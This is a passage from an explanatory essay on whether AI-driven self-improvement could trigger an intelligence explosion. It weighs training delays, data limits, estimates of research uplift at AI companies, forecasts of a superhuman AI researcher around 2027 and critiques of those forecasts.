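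Training a model takes time however good the researchers are, and the longest runs currently take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months, so researchers would have better algorithms before a model trained with the old ones was finished. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the loop, along with the possibility that only part of a model's improvement carries over into better research.

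A fixed delay wouldn't necessarily stop progress from accelerating, because each new model could be a bigger improvement than the last. It would, however, prevent the extreme case where generations of AI replace one another within days. Companies can also shorten the delay by improving an existing model after its main training run, or by using better algorithms to train for less time. But a company that uses those efficiency gains to finish sooner can't also use them to train a more capable model.

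Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models already avoid this limit by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research could work the same way, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. AI might also help build the training environments that Mechanize considers scarce. But AI is already strongest in the parts of research that a computer can check.

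### Fast progress in a narrow field

Even if the loop works, it may mainly produce AI that is very good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which help with other valuable work. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. An AI company's algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while its models became only slightly better at running a dental clinic or a drug trial.

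Hard-to-grade work is also a problem outside the AI company. An experiment on a training method may finish in an afternoon, but a drug trial takes years, and more computing power doesn't make patients respond sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow progress could become broad if AI researchers discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning on the job. A model with such an algorithm could learn dentistry or biology from the limited feedback available, much as people do. That would be a major discovery, though, and better scores on existing AI benchmarks wouldn't necessarily lead to it.

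### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. They measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where gaining one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. They assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

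They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, the average gain was 9% a point. They think 4x is very likely too high. Total research effort also increases by less than staff productivity if experiments don't speed up too.

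In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses their model to argue against an imminent explosion, concluding that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A lower uplift is enough to produce a gap that large. With the 1.55x uplift that Greenblatt guessed in April, the gain is less than 3% per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If all of the 4x had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much it gains, but a company would be unlikely to divert so many chips from experiments if it saw no benefit. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop was too weak to sustain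 itself over the period they studied, but is getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

Their calculation came out in September, before METR's report on Anthropic. Davidson thinks the report shows that each increase in AI ability adds much more research labour than expected. Davidson sees only slightly stronger evidence than before for the other two links in the loop, from labour to total research effort and from effort to better AI. Davidson therefore considers an explosion more likely than before, but "far from inevitable".

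### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reacted more strongly, concluding from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That would put Anthropic five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

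They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
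| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming the software loop takes off | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least weight. The model simulates many possible futures, and the group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Very few simulations met that condition, and in those AI improves unusually fast. The 1.7x figure is too imprecise for such a strict filter. METR wouldn't have been surprised if total progress had sped up by only 1.3x, and a lower figure would have kept slower futures in. Requiring the model to match a 1.2x speed-up in May as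 well gives a later date.

The straight-line forecast is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a feedback loop, only on AI's research taste continuing to improve at its recent pace. If that pace came partly from a one-off jump, as dprkay suspects, the forecast overestimates future improvement.

Cotra argues that if AI already makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, better models should speed them up even more. If that acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz gives a similar date for fully self-improving AI, but notes that the estimates could be wrong or new bottlenecks could appear.

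Cotra's conclusion depends on whether the acceleration compounds, which *λ*/*β* and *aλ*/*β* are meant to indicate. A doubled pace of progress isn't enough to show that it does. If *aλ*/*β* is below 1, the pace could double while AI takes over more of the research, then fall again once AI does all of it.

### Replies to the 2027 forecasts

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but became less comfortable with them within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that extra R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration and that the uplift figures are implausible. Greenblatt's formula implies that if AI made a company's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 91% of its R&D compute than the AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

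OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3x, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The question compared the newest AI with an older model, so the estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3x. Still, the answers are good evidence that asking people what they would sacrifice gives much lower estimates than asking how many times faster they feel.

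Google DeepMind's recent progress also suggests that better internal AI isn't currently the main advantage in AI research. If it were, a company that had fallen behind should have found it very hard to catch up, but the newest Gemini models have closed much of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models. Tadepalli admits that Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions whether benchmarks measure useful research ability at all. He compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's tests with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for forecasts that extend METR's horizons. Most of the AI Futures Project's November methods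 don't extend them, but Naam's doubt about benchmarks also applies to the main evidence that METR could publish about Anthropic's acceleration, which is an index of benchmark scores.

The weakest part of the November forecast is probably the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at virtually everything. In the AI Futures Project's model, this step is more AI research, which a superhuman researcher would do quickly. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report offers no evidence about this step. Someone who believes that AI will need years of slow feedback to master medicine or management can accept everything METR found at Anthropic without changing that view.
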